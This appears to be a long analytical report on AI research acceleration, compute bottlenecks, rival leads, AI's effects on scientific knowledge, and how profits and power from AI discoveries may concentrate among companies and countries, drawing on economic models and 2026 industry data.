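AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, which need compute. If the number of AI researchers rises a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, most of them may be waiting for results. This is the strongest objection to a software explosion, and Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines it in detail.

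Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of limited use without more of the other, as with bakers and ovens. Adding only one of them raises output towards a ceiling. Epoch AI took an estimate of how strongly labour and machinery complement each other in American manufacturing and applied it to AI research. Davidson calculates that, under this estimate, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today without more chips, even with unlimited brilliant AI researchers. Other estimates from the wider economy give ceilings between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

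Davidson thinks these estimates are a poor guide. They come from cases in which the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, not a thousand, and in which the number of workers grew but they didn't become smarter or faster. AI researchers can also often test an idea on a small model first, whereas a washing machine factory can't replace most of its production with small-scale trials. Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

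Algorithms have kept improving over the past decade, even though the world can now run fewer experiments close in size to the largest models. Davidson notes that the number has fallen because the largest models have grown faster than the total supply of compute. A sceptic who argues that only these experiments count, and that software improvements don't increase their number, would have to explain why algorithms still improved.

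A commenter in the Alignment Forum's discussion of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applied the bottleneck argument to extra compute instead of extra labour. If AI companies had today's staff but only one person with an abacus for a computer, one could argue by the same logic that modern chips would speed up their research only about fourfold. But the compute available for AI experiments grew by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, while research labour grew by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000, and progress didn't obviously reach a limit. This is a good reason to distrust the simple formula, but extra labour may behave differently from extra compute.

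Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which is above 1 if a company can easily replace compute with labour and below 1 if the two are complements. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used much more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make an intelligence explosion possible. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

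The data cannot show which of the two is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. The second method therefore treats the number of large experiments as fixed, although that is one of the things it needs to measure.

Davidson defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective computing power within a year, without new hardware. He puts the chance of one at 10–40%, and nobody has a firm basis for a narrower range.

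A compute bottleneck would make an intelligence explosion less likely, but it wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap between rivals. If progress depends mostly on experiments, rivals would know they need more chips to catch up, but the company with the most chips could run the most experiments and would keep its lead as long as it could keep buying more chips than anyone else.

### How far behind would a rival fall?

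All these estimates describe one company's AI, but a lead depends on two. Suppose the leader's software improves at a rate g1, and a follower's own research improves its software at a rate g2. The follower also learns from the leader through papers, departing staff, distillation or theft, and in this way closes the gap at a rate of s per year. If L is the leader's level and F is the follower's:

change in L = g1 × L

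change in F = g2 × F + s × (L − F)

If the leader grows faster and the rates stay constant, the follower ends up at a fixed share of the leader's level:

F / L = s / (s + g1 − g2)

If s is 1, the follower closes about 63% of an unchanging gap in a year. This is roughly in line with Mansfield's survey, in which rivals typically learned how a new product worked within about a year. At that value of s, the follower settles at 67% of the leader's level if g1 exceeds g2 by 0.5, and at 17% if g1 exceeds g2 by 5.

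These two followers are almost the same number of months behind. If the follower's own growth rate is 1, the leader's software improves about 4.5-fold a year in the first case and about 400-fold in the second. The follower reaches the leader's current level after 3.2 months in the first case and 3.6 months in the second. A lag could therefore stay at three or four months, like the one between open and closed models, while the difference in what the models can do grows rapidly.

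The gap stops widening because a larger gap leaves more to copy. Where the follower settles depends on how the difference in growth rates compares with the speed of learning, s. To stay at 67% of the leader's level when the leader's rate is higher by 5, the follower would have to learn ten times as fast. If the leader publishes nothing and uses its best models only internally, s might fall to 0.2, and the follower would then settle at about 4%.

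These numbers are only illustrations, since the growth rates would not stay constant in a real explosion. If the leader kept accelerating, the follower's share would keep shrinking. A follower that falls too far behind may also lose the absorptive capacity to understand what the leader is doing, which would lower s when it most needs to learn. But the follower will eventually automate its own research too, which will raise g2.

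Davidson and Houlden's equations can show how much difference that makes. Under the same median settings, if a rival with equal hardware automates its research three months after the leader and copies nothing, the leader is soon about nine doublings ahead, or roughly 500-fold. That is equivalent to running 500 times as many copies of the AI on the same chips. But the leader is also the first to run short of improvements, so its lead shrinks to about sevenfold one year after it automated and 1.6-fold after two years.

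In this example, the three-month lead becomes enormous and then mostly disappears, even without leaks. Whether the leader stays ahead depends on what it does during the first year. It could use its profits to buy most of the world's new chips, leaving the rival with less hardware, or persuade its government to restrict competitors. Bostrom feared that a project might use such a period to make itself impossible to challenge, in which case it would not matter if the rival's software later caught up. A rival that knows this has a strong reason to steal the leader's model weights, which would close most of the gap at once.

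### The atomic bomb and other sudden jumps

The research group AI Impacts looked for past technologies that suddenly leapt ahead of their trend. It found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, along with 53 smaller or less certain jumps. Such jumps do happen, but the group's count is a poor guide to how common they are because it went looking for likely examples.

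A big jump doesn't always bring a useful lead. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which first sailed in 1859, was so large that nobody built a longer ship for about forty years, but it was a commercial failure. A company whose AI leaps ahead on a test could find that customers don't need the extra ability, or that laboratories can't keep up with it.

The first nuclear weapons are the closest historical example of an advantage that could have been decisive. AI Impacts estimated that they raised explosive power per kilogram by as much as thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate would have, though it found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The United States was the only country with the weapon for four years, from its first test in July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a copy made with the help of spies.

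The United States did not turn this monopoly into lasting control. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to force it to agree, but the American government did not. The United States also had few bombs to fight with, nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. Being first to make a bomb did not give it the capacity to make hundreds, just as having the best AI researcher would not provide the chips to run a million copies of it.

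The atomic lead shows how long a determined rival took to catch up with a technology that did not advance for a while, and that a leader may choose not to exploit its position. However, a bomb can't help design the next one, so the atomic lead doesn't show what happens when a technology speeds up its own development.

Industrialisation is a better test of feedback, because machines helped to make better machines. Britain industrialised first, and several Western countries caught up within a century. But the income gap between Western countries and the rest grew much wider, as Comin and Mestieri's figures show. Knowledge spread quickly to neighbours with the skills and money to use it, and much more slowly to everyone else. AI could follow the same pattern, with a few companies close together and the rest far behind.

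### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

By October 2026, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of its AI research and development as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, and people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

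Seven weeks after Argon's release, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview with the *Financial Times*. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. AI now helps Google's researchers to design models, adjust their settings, produce training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu said that people would keep overseeing the process.

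Both accounts may be accurate. The report came out with the first of the four models, and AI may have contributed more to the later ones. AI can also help a lot without speeding up the whole process very much. If it did half of all research work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would go only twice as fast. If it did 80% instantly, research would go five times as fast. Writing code is only one part of the work, and researchers who finish it sooner may spend longer waiting for their experiments.

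Both accounts come from a company that has something to gain from them, since a safety report of no acceleration reassures regulators and talk of self-improvement appeals to investors. A fast run of releases is also weak evidence of faster research, because a company can develop several versions of a model at the same time and release them one after another. It would be more informative to know how quickly Google DeepMind's models improve for a fixed amount of compute, and whether that rate is rising.

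The rankings of the leading companies give some indirect evidence, since a company with a strong feedback loop that the others lacked should be pulling away. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) shows that Google caught up with OpenAI in September. Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' main index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash range, which was released more than seven months earlier. By early December, Anthropic had the highest score among released models. Anthropic and OpenAI had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with internal models within weeks of each other, so their unreleased systems were probably not far apart either.

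Google's recovery shows that a rival can catch up in a single release, but few rivals have its money, chips and researchers. Argon matched Astra but wrote more than twice as much text per task, and Artificial Analysis calculated that it would cost about a fifth more to run than Astra without an introductory discount.

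## Will AI make the common stock of science richer or narrower?

Scientists outside the AI companies still produce most shared scientific knowledge. AI is changing how they work, and it may affect which questions they study, how carefully they answer them and how much they tell one another. Shared knowledge could therefore become narrower even if every result stays public.

### Forty-one million papers

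*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is the largest study of this question. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

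The team trained a language model to read titles and abstracts and identify the papers that used AI. Tested against a sample that experts had labelled by hand, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a scale that penalises both false alarms and misses. It identified about 311,000 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total, but missed any that used AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became leaders of research projects 1.37 years sooner.

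As a group, however, AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. The team used a second language model to represent each paper as a point, with papers on similar topics close together. They then sampled 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, measured the distance from each sample's centre to its most distant paper, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers, and the difference appeared in all six fields. Scientists used AI most on topics with plenty of data.

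The study also reports 22% less "engagement" between scientists. Among later papers that cite the same discovery, engagement is the share of pairs in which one paper cites the other. Hao and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that scientists crowd around popular AI results without forming new fields. But papers that cite the same AI paper also cover about 3.5% more ground than papers that cite the same non-AI paper, so their authors may have less reason to cite one another.

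None of this shows that science as a whole has narrowed. The study compares AI papers with other papers, and an extra AI paper doesn't reduce what the others cover. A field narrows only if scientists write AI papers instead of more unusual ones.

The study can't establish cause either, as the researchers acknowledge. Scientists who already preferred popular topics, or who had more money and better colleagues, may have been more likely to take up AI. The advantages for individuals remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but their size depends heavily on the method. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024), a draft of the study, reported that AI users published only 67% more papers but became leaders four years sooner, with about the same narrowing, 4.96%.

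Most of the data also predate current AI agents. The most common methods in the sample included support vector machines and other older tools that find patterns in large datasets, so scientists would naturally use them where such datasets existed. An agent that can read the literature of an unfamiliar field might lead scientists to areas without large datasets. The data end in March 2025, and the team calls its analysis of the years since ChatGPT's release preliminary.

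### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold 2 offers a better test of cause, because its predictions arrived suddenly and were much better for some proteins than for others. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) used these differences to study about 530,000 proteins. Where AlphaFold could predict a whole protein with confidence, laboratories deposited 41% more measured structures than they otherwise would have. Deposits of additional structures for proteins already measured rose by 64%.

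Researchers did not determine more structures of previously unmeasured proteins, and the new proteins they did measure tended to be similar to known ones. Structures from new protein families became less common. Later AI systems will train on these data, so they may also work best on familiar proteins.

Hill and Stein (2026) counted papers about what proteins do and reached a more hopeful conclusion in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. After AlphaFold's release, basic research on proteins without a measured structure rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Early-stage drug research had not shown a similar increase after three years.

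Both findings could be right. Laboratories that measure structures may have used the predictions to study familiar proteins in more detail, while other biologists used them to start work on neglected ones. The total number of measured structures barely changed, so some of the 41% increase may be work shifted from badly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. But Hill and Stein also cite a study by Qian in which structural biologists moved away from well-predicted proteins, so the evidence on laboratories is unsettled.

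### When does AI favour safe research?

Economists have modelled when AI should lead scientists towards safe questions and when towards novel ones. In *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025), questions are points on a line. A known answer helps us predict the answers to nearby questions, but uncertainty grows with distance. If two known points are close enough together, AI can answer any question between them perfectly, but it can't answer questions beyond the last known point. If we know a drug's effects at 10 and 50 milligrams, AI may be able to predict its effects at 30 but not at 100.

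Scientists choose how far to step beyond the last known point, and their reward depends on how useful the new answer is to others. Without AI, a step of length d is worth:

d − d²/(6q)

Here q is the highest level of uncertainty at which people will still act on an answer. With AI, the step is worth the full d if it is within the AI's range.

Suppose q is 10 and research costs almost nothing. Without AI, the best step is 30, which is worth 15. An AI with a range of 10 makes no difference, because a step of 10 would be worth only 10. If the range is 20, the scientist does better by taking a step of 20, which is worth 20, so research becomes less novel. If the range is 40, the best step is 40, and research becomes more novel than without AI.

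In this model, AI reduces novelty only when it is moderately capable. Gans adds that this effect disappears if research is expensive enough. That seems doubtful, because an AI whose range exactly matches the scientist's usual step makes that step more valuable at no extra cost. If the AI's range were slightly shorter, the scientist should still be tempted to take a shorter step, however expensive research is.

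Less novelty isn't necessarily bad here, since people gain more from perfect answers to questions close to existing knowledge than from uncertain answers to more distant ones. The assumption that AI can only fill gaps in existing knowledge fits AlphaFold better than the models that solved open mathematical problems in 2026.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) finds almost the opposite pattern for companies. In its model, companies innovate by combining existing ideas. Combining distant ideas is more likely to fail but brings larger gains when it works. The innovator then profits until the next innovation replaces its product. AI makes distant combinations easier, which favours bold research, but it also helps rivals, so the profits don't last as long.

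In the main simulation, companies become bolder until AI does about 80% of research tasks, and then more cautious. With other settings, the turning point comes at about 25%. Both percentages are illustrative and were not estimated from data. The reversal depends on the assumption that bold innovations give rivals more to build on than cautious ones do. Without it, more automation always makes research bolder.

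The models differ partly because they use different rewards. In Gans's model, scientists benefit from being useful and keep that reward after a later discovery, much as academics keep the credit for work that others have surpassed. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, companies lose their profits when someone overtakes them. If both models are roughly right, very capable AI would make academic research more novel and commercial research more cautious. Moving research from universities to companies could then narrow the range of questions studied, even if the companies published everything.

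### Races, secrecy and careless work

Academics keep the credit for past work when others surpass it, but they can lose credit for current work if a rival publishes first. Whether AI will make researchers hide promising problems, as Tao worries, depends on how much credit they expect to lose. Hill and Stein measured the loss in structural biology in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025). Scientists in that field deposit each structure in a public archive that keeps it hidden until around publication. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races in which separate teams had deposited the same structure before either could see the other's. They also asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect in such a race.

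| | Scientists' estimate | Archive data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that a scooped team still publishes | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

Scientists greatly overestimated the danger of sharing findings early. About 80% said they rarely or never shared findings before a journal published them, so exaggerated fear may be keeping results out of the common stock for months.

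AI could make the fear of being beaten to publication more realistic by letting rivals finish sooner. The penalty for finishing second may also be larger in mathematics, because a second measurement of a protein helps to confirm the first, while a second proof along the same lines adds little. Reputation also affects who gets credit. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of their combined citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. If the same holds for AI companies, a little-known mathematician could publish before a famous company and still get less attention.

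Races also make work less careful. In *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), the structures that looked most promising in advance were 60% more likely to be in a race than the least promising ones. Teams finished the most promising structures more than two months faster, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern was weaker among government-funded groups that cared less about publishing first, which suggests that competition was at least part of the cause.

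Other scientists eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these experiments, at about $120,000 per structure, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

In a model from *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, scientists rewarded for being first evolve towards smaller, less reliable studies, but the effect is weaker when each study takes more effort to start. AI makes many studies easier to start, so by this logic it would encourage more hasty ones. It can also make checking easier, especially in mathematics, where the proof checker Lean would reject a false step even in a hurried proof.

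### If people stop solving problems in public

People also add to shared knowledge while solving their own problems. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and a little about the disease, and colleagues may learn from what the doctor finds out about the disease. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI gives the doctor a good answer about the patient. In the model, the doctor makes less effort, so colleagues learn less. The doctor has little reason to consider this loss, because it falls mostly on other people.

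Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a simplified version:

next year's general knowledge = (1 − δ) × this year's + λ × effort

Here δ is the share of knowledge lost each year, and λ is how much each unit of effort adds. Suppose 10% is lost each year and people's effort exactly replaces it. If AI permanently halves their effort, the stock eventually falls by half. But a doctor who knows less about disease in general also learns less from a hard case, so effort falls again and the stock falls further. In the full model, this can continue until no general knowledge is left.

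Such a collapse requires AI to be accurate enough and people to respond by sharply cutting their own effort. Nobody has measured how much they cut it. A summary from the MIT Stone Center nevertheless suggests a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. That would be a drastic response to a danger whose main cause hasn't been measured, and it would deprive people of good advice.

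The main model also leaves out general knowledge that AI produces, such as the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some of its own data, the worst outcome still leaves some general knowledge. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that adding them would change its results about stability. Older experts could preserve knowledge, but only if they have someone to teach. In Hao and colleagues' data, teams that used AI averaged two junior scientists, compared with nearly three in other teams.

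People may also go back to learning skills themselves when AI's answers fail. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a model in which easy copying from AI leaves people no better off in the long run, unless they relearn a skill after a copied answer fails. Scientists have strong reasons to relearn, since a wrong answer can ruin an experiment.

The best-known evidence of a decline comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. A study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, cited by Kallel and El Louadi, found that activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to places with restricted access to ChatGPT. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite evidence that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

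Some of the missing questions had probably been answered on the site before, so the loss of new knowledge may be smaller than a quarter. Kallel and El Louadi add that the same reasoning may now take place in private chats. That would still be a loss to the shared stock, because other programmers can't search those chats for solutions, although the company that runs the chatbot may learn from them.

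People may also use the time AI saves them to produce other public knowledge. The scientists in Google's survey said they put most of their saved time back into research, which is the opposite of what would lead to collapse in the collapse model. But programmers who get a quick answer from AI may have less reason to contribute to public knowledge.

### Finding, reading and checking what is already known

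AI could also enrich the shared stock by making existing knowledge easier to use. In the collapse model, better pooling of what people know always raises welfare and makes a collapse less likely.

Agrawal and colleagues describe AI as a better way to search the enormous number of ways to combine ideas. OpenAI's solution to Erdős's distance problem is a good example, because mathematicians could have made the connection to algebraic number theory from published work, but nobody had.

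Translation helps in a similar way. A chemist who reads only English can ask a model to translate a Japanese paper, or to explain a physics paper in terms a chemist would know. Formal checking lets mathematicians rely on a stranger's theorem, though it can't show whether a laboratory measured something correctly.

Easier searching can narrow what scientists read. In 2008, James Evans, who also co-wrote the *Nature* study, found that as journals went online, scientists cited fewer and more recent articles. An AI model that recommends the same famous papers to everyone could have the same effect. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one worsens people's learning on at least one subject, while systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve it. Relying on a few general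 models could therefore harm the common stock of science even if those models were free.

New combinations of ideas are also of limited use to laboratories that already have a backlog of hypotheses to test. The benefit is clearer when AI supplies finished information that people lacked. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) found in *AI-qualizing Science* that AlphaFold benefited researchers at lower-ranked universities, who could now look up a predicted protein structure for free. Measuring one might have cost $100,000 or more.

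## Who gains when a discovery spreads?

A free AlphaFold structure saves a biologist the cost of measuring it, but a drug company that uses the same structure may earn far more by selling a medicine.

### Profit, capability and power

People who worry that AI will concentrate the gains from science may mean profit, research capability or political power, which is the ability to make rules that others must follow. The history of the CAT scanner, which uses X-rays to make cross-sectional images of the body, shows that someone can have any one of these without the other two.

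In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece describes how Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, developed the CT scanner. EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed more training and servicing than EMI could provide, but two American companies, General Electric and Technicare, were already equipped to provide both. They copied the scanner's main features and improved on them. By 1978 EMI had lost its market lead, and General Electric soon took first place. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in 1979, the same year the failure of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover.

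According to Teece, the US government was worried about the cost of health care and in 1977 began requiring official approval before anyone bought expensive equipment such as CT scanners, which severely reduced the market. EMI had invented the scanner but earned little from it, while General Electric profited. Officials could decide how many hospitals got scanners, even though they could not build one and earned nothing from them.

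Profit and capability can also lead to power. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson of Forethought warns that advanced AI could transform the foundations of democracy as well as the economy. Rulers have always needed officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. A group that could replace them with AI would not need their consent, even if it had lost money on AI for years.

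### The 2% that innovators kept

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American companies outside farming kept about 2.2% of the total value of innovation as extra profit between 1948 and 2001, a result quoted in ITIF's *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*. If innovators keep most of the gains, profits should rise with productivity, but if competitors copy them, prices should fall instead and customers should benefit.

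Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gains at first, and that this share shrank by about 20% a year. If an invention saves the economy $100 a year forever, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less every year after that. At a 9% annual discount rate, the invention is worth about $1,210, and the innovator gets about $26 of that, or 2.2%.

The estimate is indirect, because nobody can observe the value of every innovation. Some productivity growth comes from publicly funded research or better-educated workers, and crediting it to companies makes the share they kept look too small. The figure also leaves out the normal return on investment and researchers' wages. The data end in 2001, before Google and Facebook became large.

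Some innovators can keep a large share of the gains even when the average is this low. A company that used a patent to keep half of the same savings for 12 years, and nothing afterwards, would get about 32% of the total. Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people join, can protect a company for longer than a patent because a rival with equally good software still lacks the users.

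Even a 2.2% share could make a few companies very rich. If AI discoveries were eventually worth $10 trillion a year, that share would be $220 billion. Only three or four companies might divide it, whereas thousands shared the profits that Nordhaus measured.

### Factories, trials and sales forces

*Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986) offers a general explanation for cases like EMI's. To earn money from an invention, a company nearly always needs what Teece calls complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and servicing. If the invention is hard to copy, the inventor has time to build or rent them, but if it is easy to copy, many companies can soon offer the product, and most of the profit goes to whoever owns the assets they all need.

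Who gains depends partly on how specialised the assets needed to make and sell an invention are. Ordinary equipment can make most of a running shoe, so the inventor of a new one can choose among many manufacturers. Heart pacemakers were easy to imitate, but selling them took specialised marketing, so the companies with the best access to it won.

Suppose an AI company discovers that blocking a certain protein would slow Parkinson's disease, and publishes the finding for anyone to use. Many laboratories could design a molecule to block the protein, especially with AI's help, but few could pay to test it in patients. Only 13.8% of drugs that enter clinical trials win approval in the United States, according to ITIF. At that rate, a company has to start trials of about seven drugs for each one it can sell.

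If dozens of laboratories offer molecules and only a few large companies can afford the trials, those companies can bargain for most of the profit. Better AI would strengthen their position by producing more molecules for the same number of trials. The AI company would get recognition, and patients might get a drug that would otherwise have come years later or not at all.

Publishing the target freely would not necessarily make the drug cheap. A company with a patent on the only molecule that works can charge whatever health systems will pay, even if the target cost it nothing. The price is more likely to fall if several companies develop different molecules for the same protein, which free publication allows. But they may compete on marketing rather than price. After Merck patented the antibiotic streptomycin in 1948, rivals could avoid such patents by making slightly different molecules.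 According to Teece, drug companies then stopped licensing their products to one another and built sales forces to win over doctors.

### Will a few companies dominate the sale of AI?

AI models are expensive to develop and cheap to run, which favours companies with many customers. Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence* that spending on computing power for leading models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. One model can also serve programmers, doctors and travel agents, so a large company can spread the development cost over many markets.

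Suppose each leading company has to spend $20 billion a year on development, and customers together pay $100 billion a year more than it costs to run the models. The market can support five such companies. If each company's development costs triple while the $100 billion surplus doubles, the market can support three.

Korinek and Vipra compare the AI market with the early years of digital platforms, when many companies lost money for years until one or a few survived and began to earn monopoly profits. AI has weaker network effects, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. But customers are reluctant to switch, and a company with a better internal model may develop the next one faster.

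Early evidence pointed towards competition among AI developers. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every rival. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92%. Korinek and Vipra thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

#### Prices in 2026

Open-weight models have kept pressure on prices. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens. Without the cut, DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro would have been better value, as Woolf (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. OpenAI also cut the price of its mid-range model by 20%, and Anthropic abandoned a planned price rise. In *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, Liu (2026) links both decisions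 to Chinese competition.

These cuts did not include Sol, the most powerful model in the same OpenAI family. Sol had launched a month earlier at $30 per million output tokens, 25 times Luna's new price. Customers still got more for their money, because Sol cost the same as the weaker model it replaced. But competition seems to lower prices most for work that several models can do, and a scientist who needs the best available model has fewer alternatives.

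Some of the low prices may not last. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chinese developers cut their prices by as much as 99% in six months, though at least one chose to charge as much as the leading American companies. An unnamed insider told the state-run Global Times that DeepSeek was charging little more than the cost of electricity (*Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, 2026). In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla identifies this as the first rise in list prices for an open model.

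#### Revenue without profit

Revenue is much more concentrated than the ability to build a good model. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

Of Anthropic and OpenAI, only Anthropic seems to be making money from its operations. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $17 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, according to CFi.CN's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026). OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and, on a similar basis, lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. The companies account for cloud sales differently, which explains part of the difference in revenue.

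OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that revenue ended November at an annual rate of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% lower than the company had hoped. Like EMI, OpenAI had more success with discovery than with profit, and that autumn it was publishing hundreds of mathematical results that no other company had matched.

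These losses don't show that the market will remain competitive. In Korinek and Vipra's account of digital platforms, heavy losses came just before most competitors disappeared. The main reason to expect a different outcome is that customers can keep running an open-weight model even if its developer goes bankrupt, though someone would still have to pay for the next model.

If AI companies keep undercutting one another, much of the profit may go to the owners of what they all need, as Teece's argument predicts. Korinek and Vipra cite a February 2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Google designs its own AI chips, and Amazon and Microsoft have worked on theirs, partly to avoid depending on Nvidia.

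### When the research moves to another country

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so automating research could move some scientific income there. Suppose a Brazilian drug company pays its chemists $10 million a year and replaces half their work with American AI that costs $1 million. The company saves $4 million, the AI provider receives $1 million, and the chemists lose $5 million in wages. Brazil as a whole is $1 million worse off until the chemists find other work, although it may gain from faster research.

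If only one provider sold AI that was good enough, it could charge nearly $5 million, and almost none of the saving would stay in Brazil. Countries that buy AI therefore have a strong interest in competition among the companies that sell it, even if all of them are American.

Countries with factories have more to bargain with. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson imagines American AI instructing German workers how to build advanced robots with their existing machines. If several AI companies compete for the work, the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains. The new robots would also be in Germany, where they could help build the next generation.

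The American company RCA did most to develop colour television, but Teece writes that American manufacturers missed out on most of the profits, partly because they were not competitive at making the sets. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether an authoritarian country could likewise lose the race to develop advanced AI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

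Governments can also demand a share of the profits in return for access to their markets or factories. Teece argues that this works best for a country that offers something the innovator cannot get elsewhere. A small, poor country has little to withhold, so it would gain mainly as a customer, through cheaper medicines or better crops. Those gains could still be large, but the history of earlier technologies suggests they may reach many people late.

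### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries grew faster than the rest. It says the US government is laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI, partly through technology exports. Davidson considers a more extreme possibility, in which one country eventually produces more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone.

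Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same share of world output. Davidson argues that growth could instead speed up once AI and robots can do all human work, because an economy could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy:

output after t years = Y / (1 − k × Y × t)

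Here Y is the country's output at the start, and k determines how fast output grows. If k is 0.001, a country that starts with an output of 60 initially grows at 6% a year, and one that starts with 40 initially grows at 4%.

| Years | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
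| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives the larger country infinite output before the end of year 17, so it could only describe growth over a limited period. Davidson also notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

#### Trade and imitation

The model assumes the two countries do not trade. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the rest of the world could outgrow the United States, which produces only about a quarter of world output. Davidson concludes a country would need to produce more than half of world output to pull away. He thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

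But no country makes everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-manufacturing machines. Davidson replies that if output were doubling every year or faster, a country might accept a temporary loss in return for lasting dominance, or gradually separate from its trading partners.

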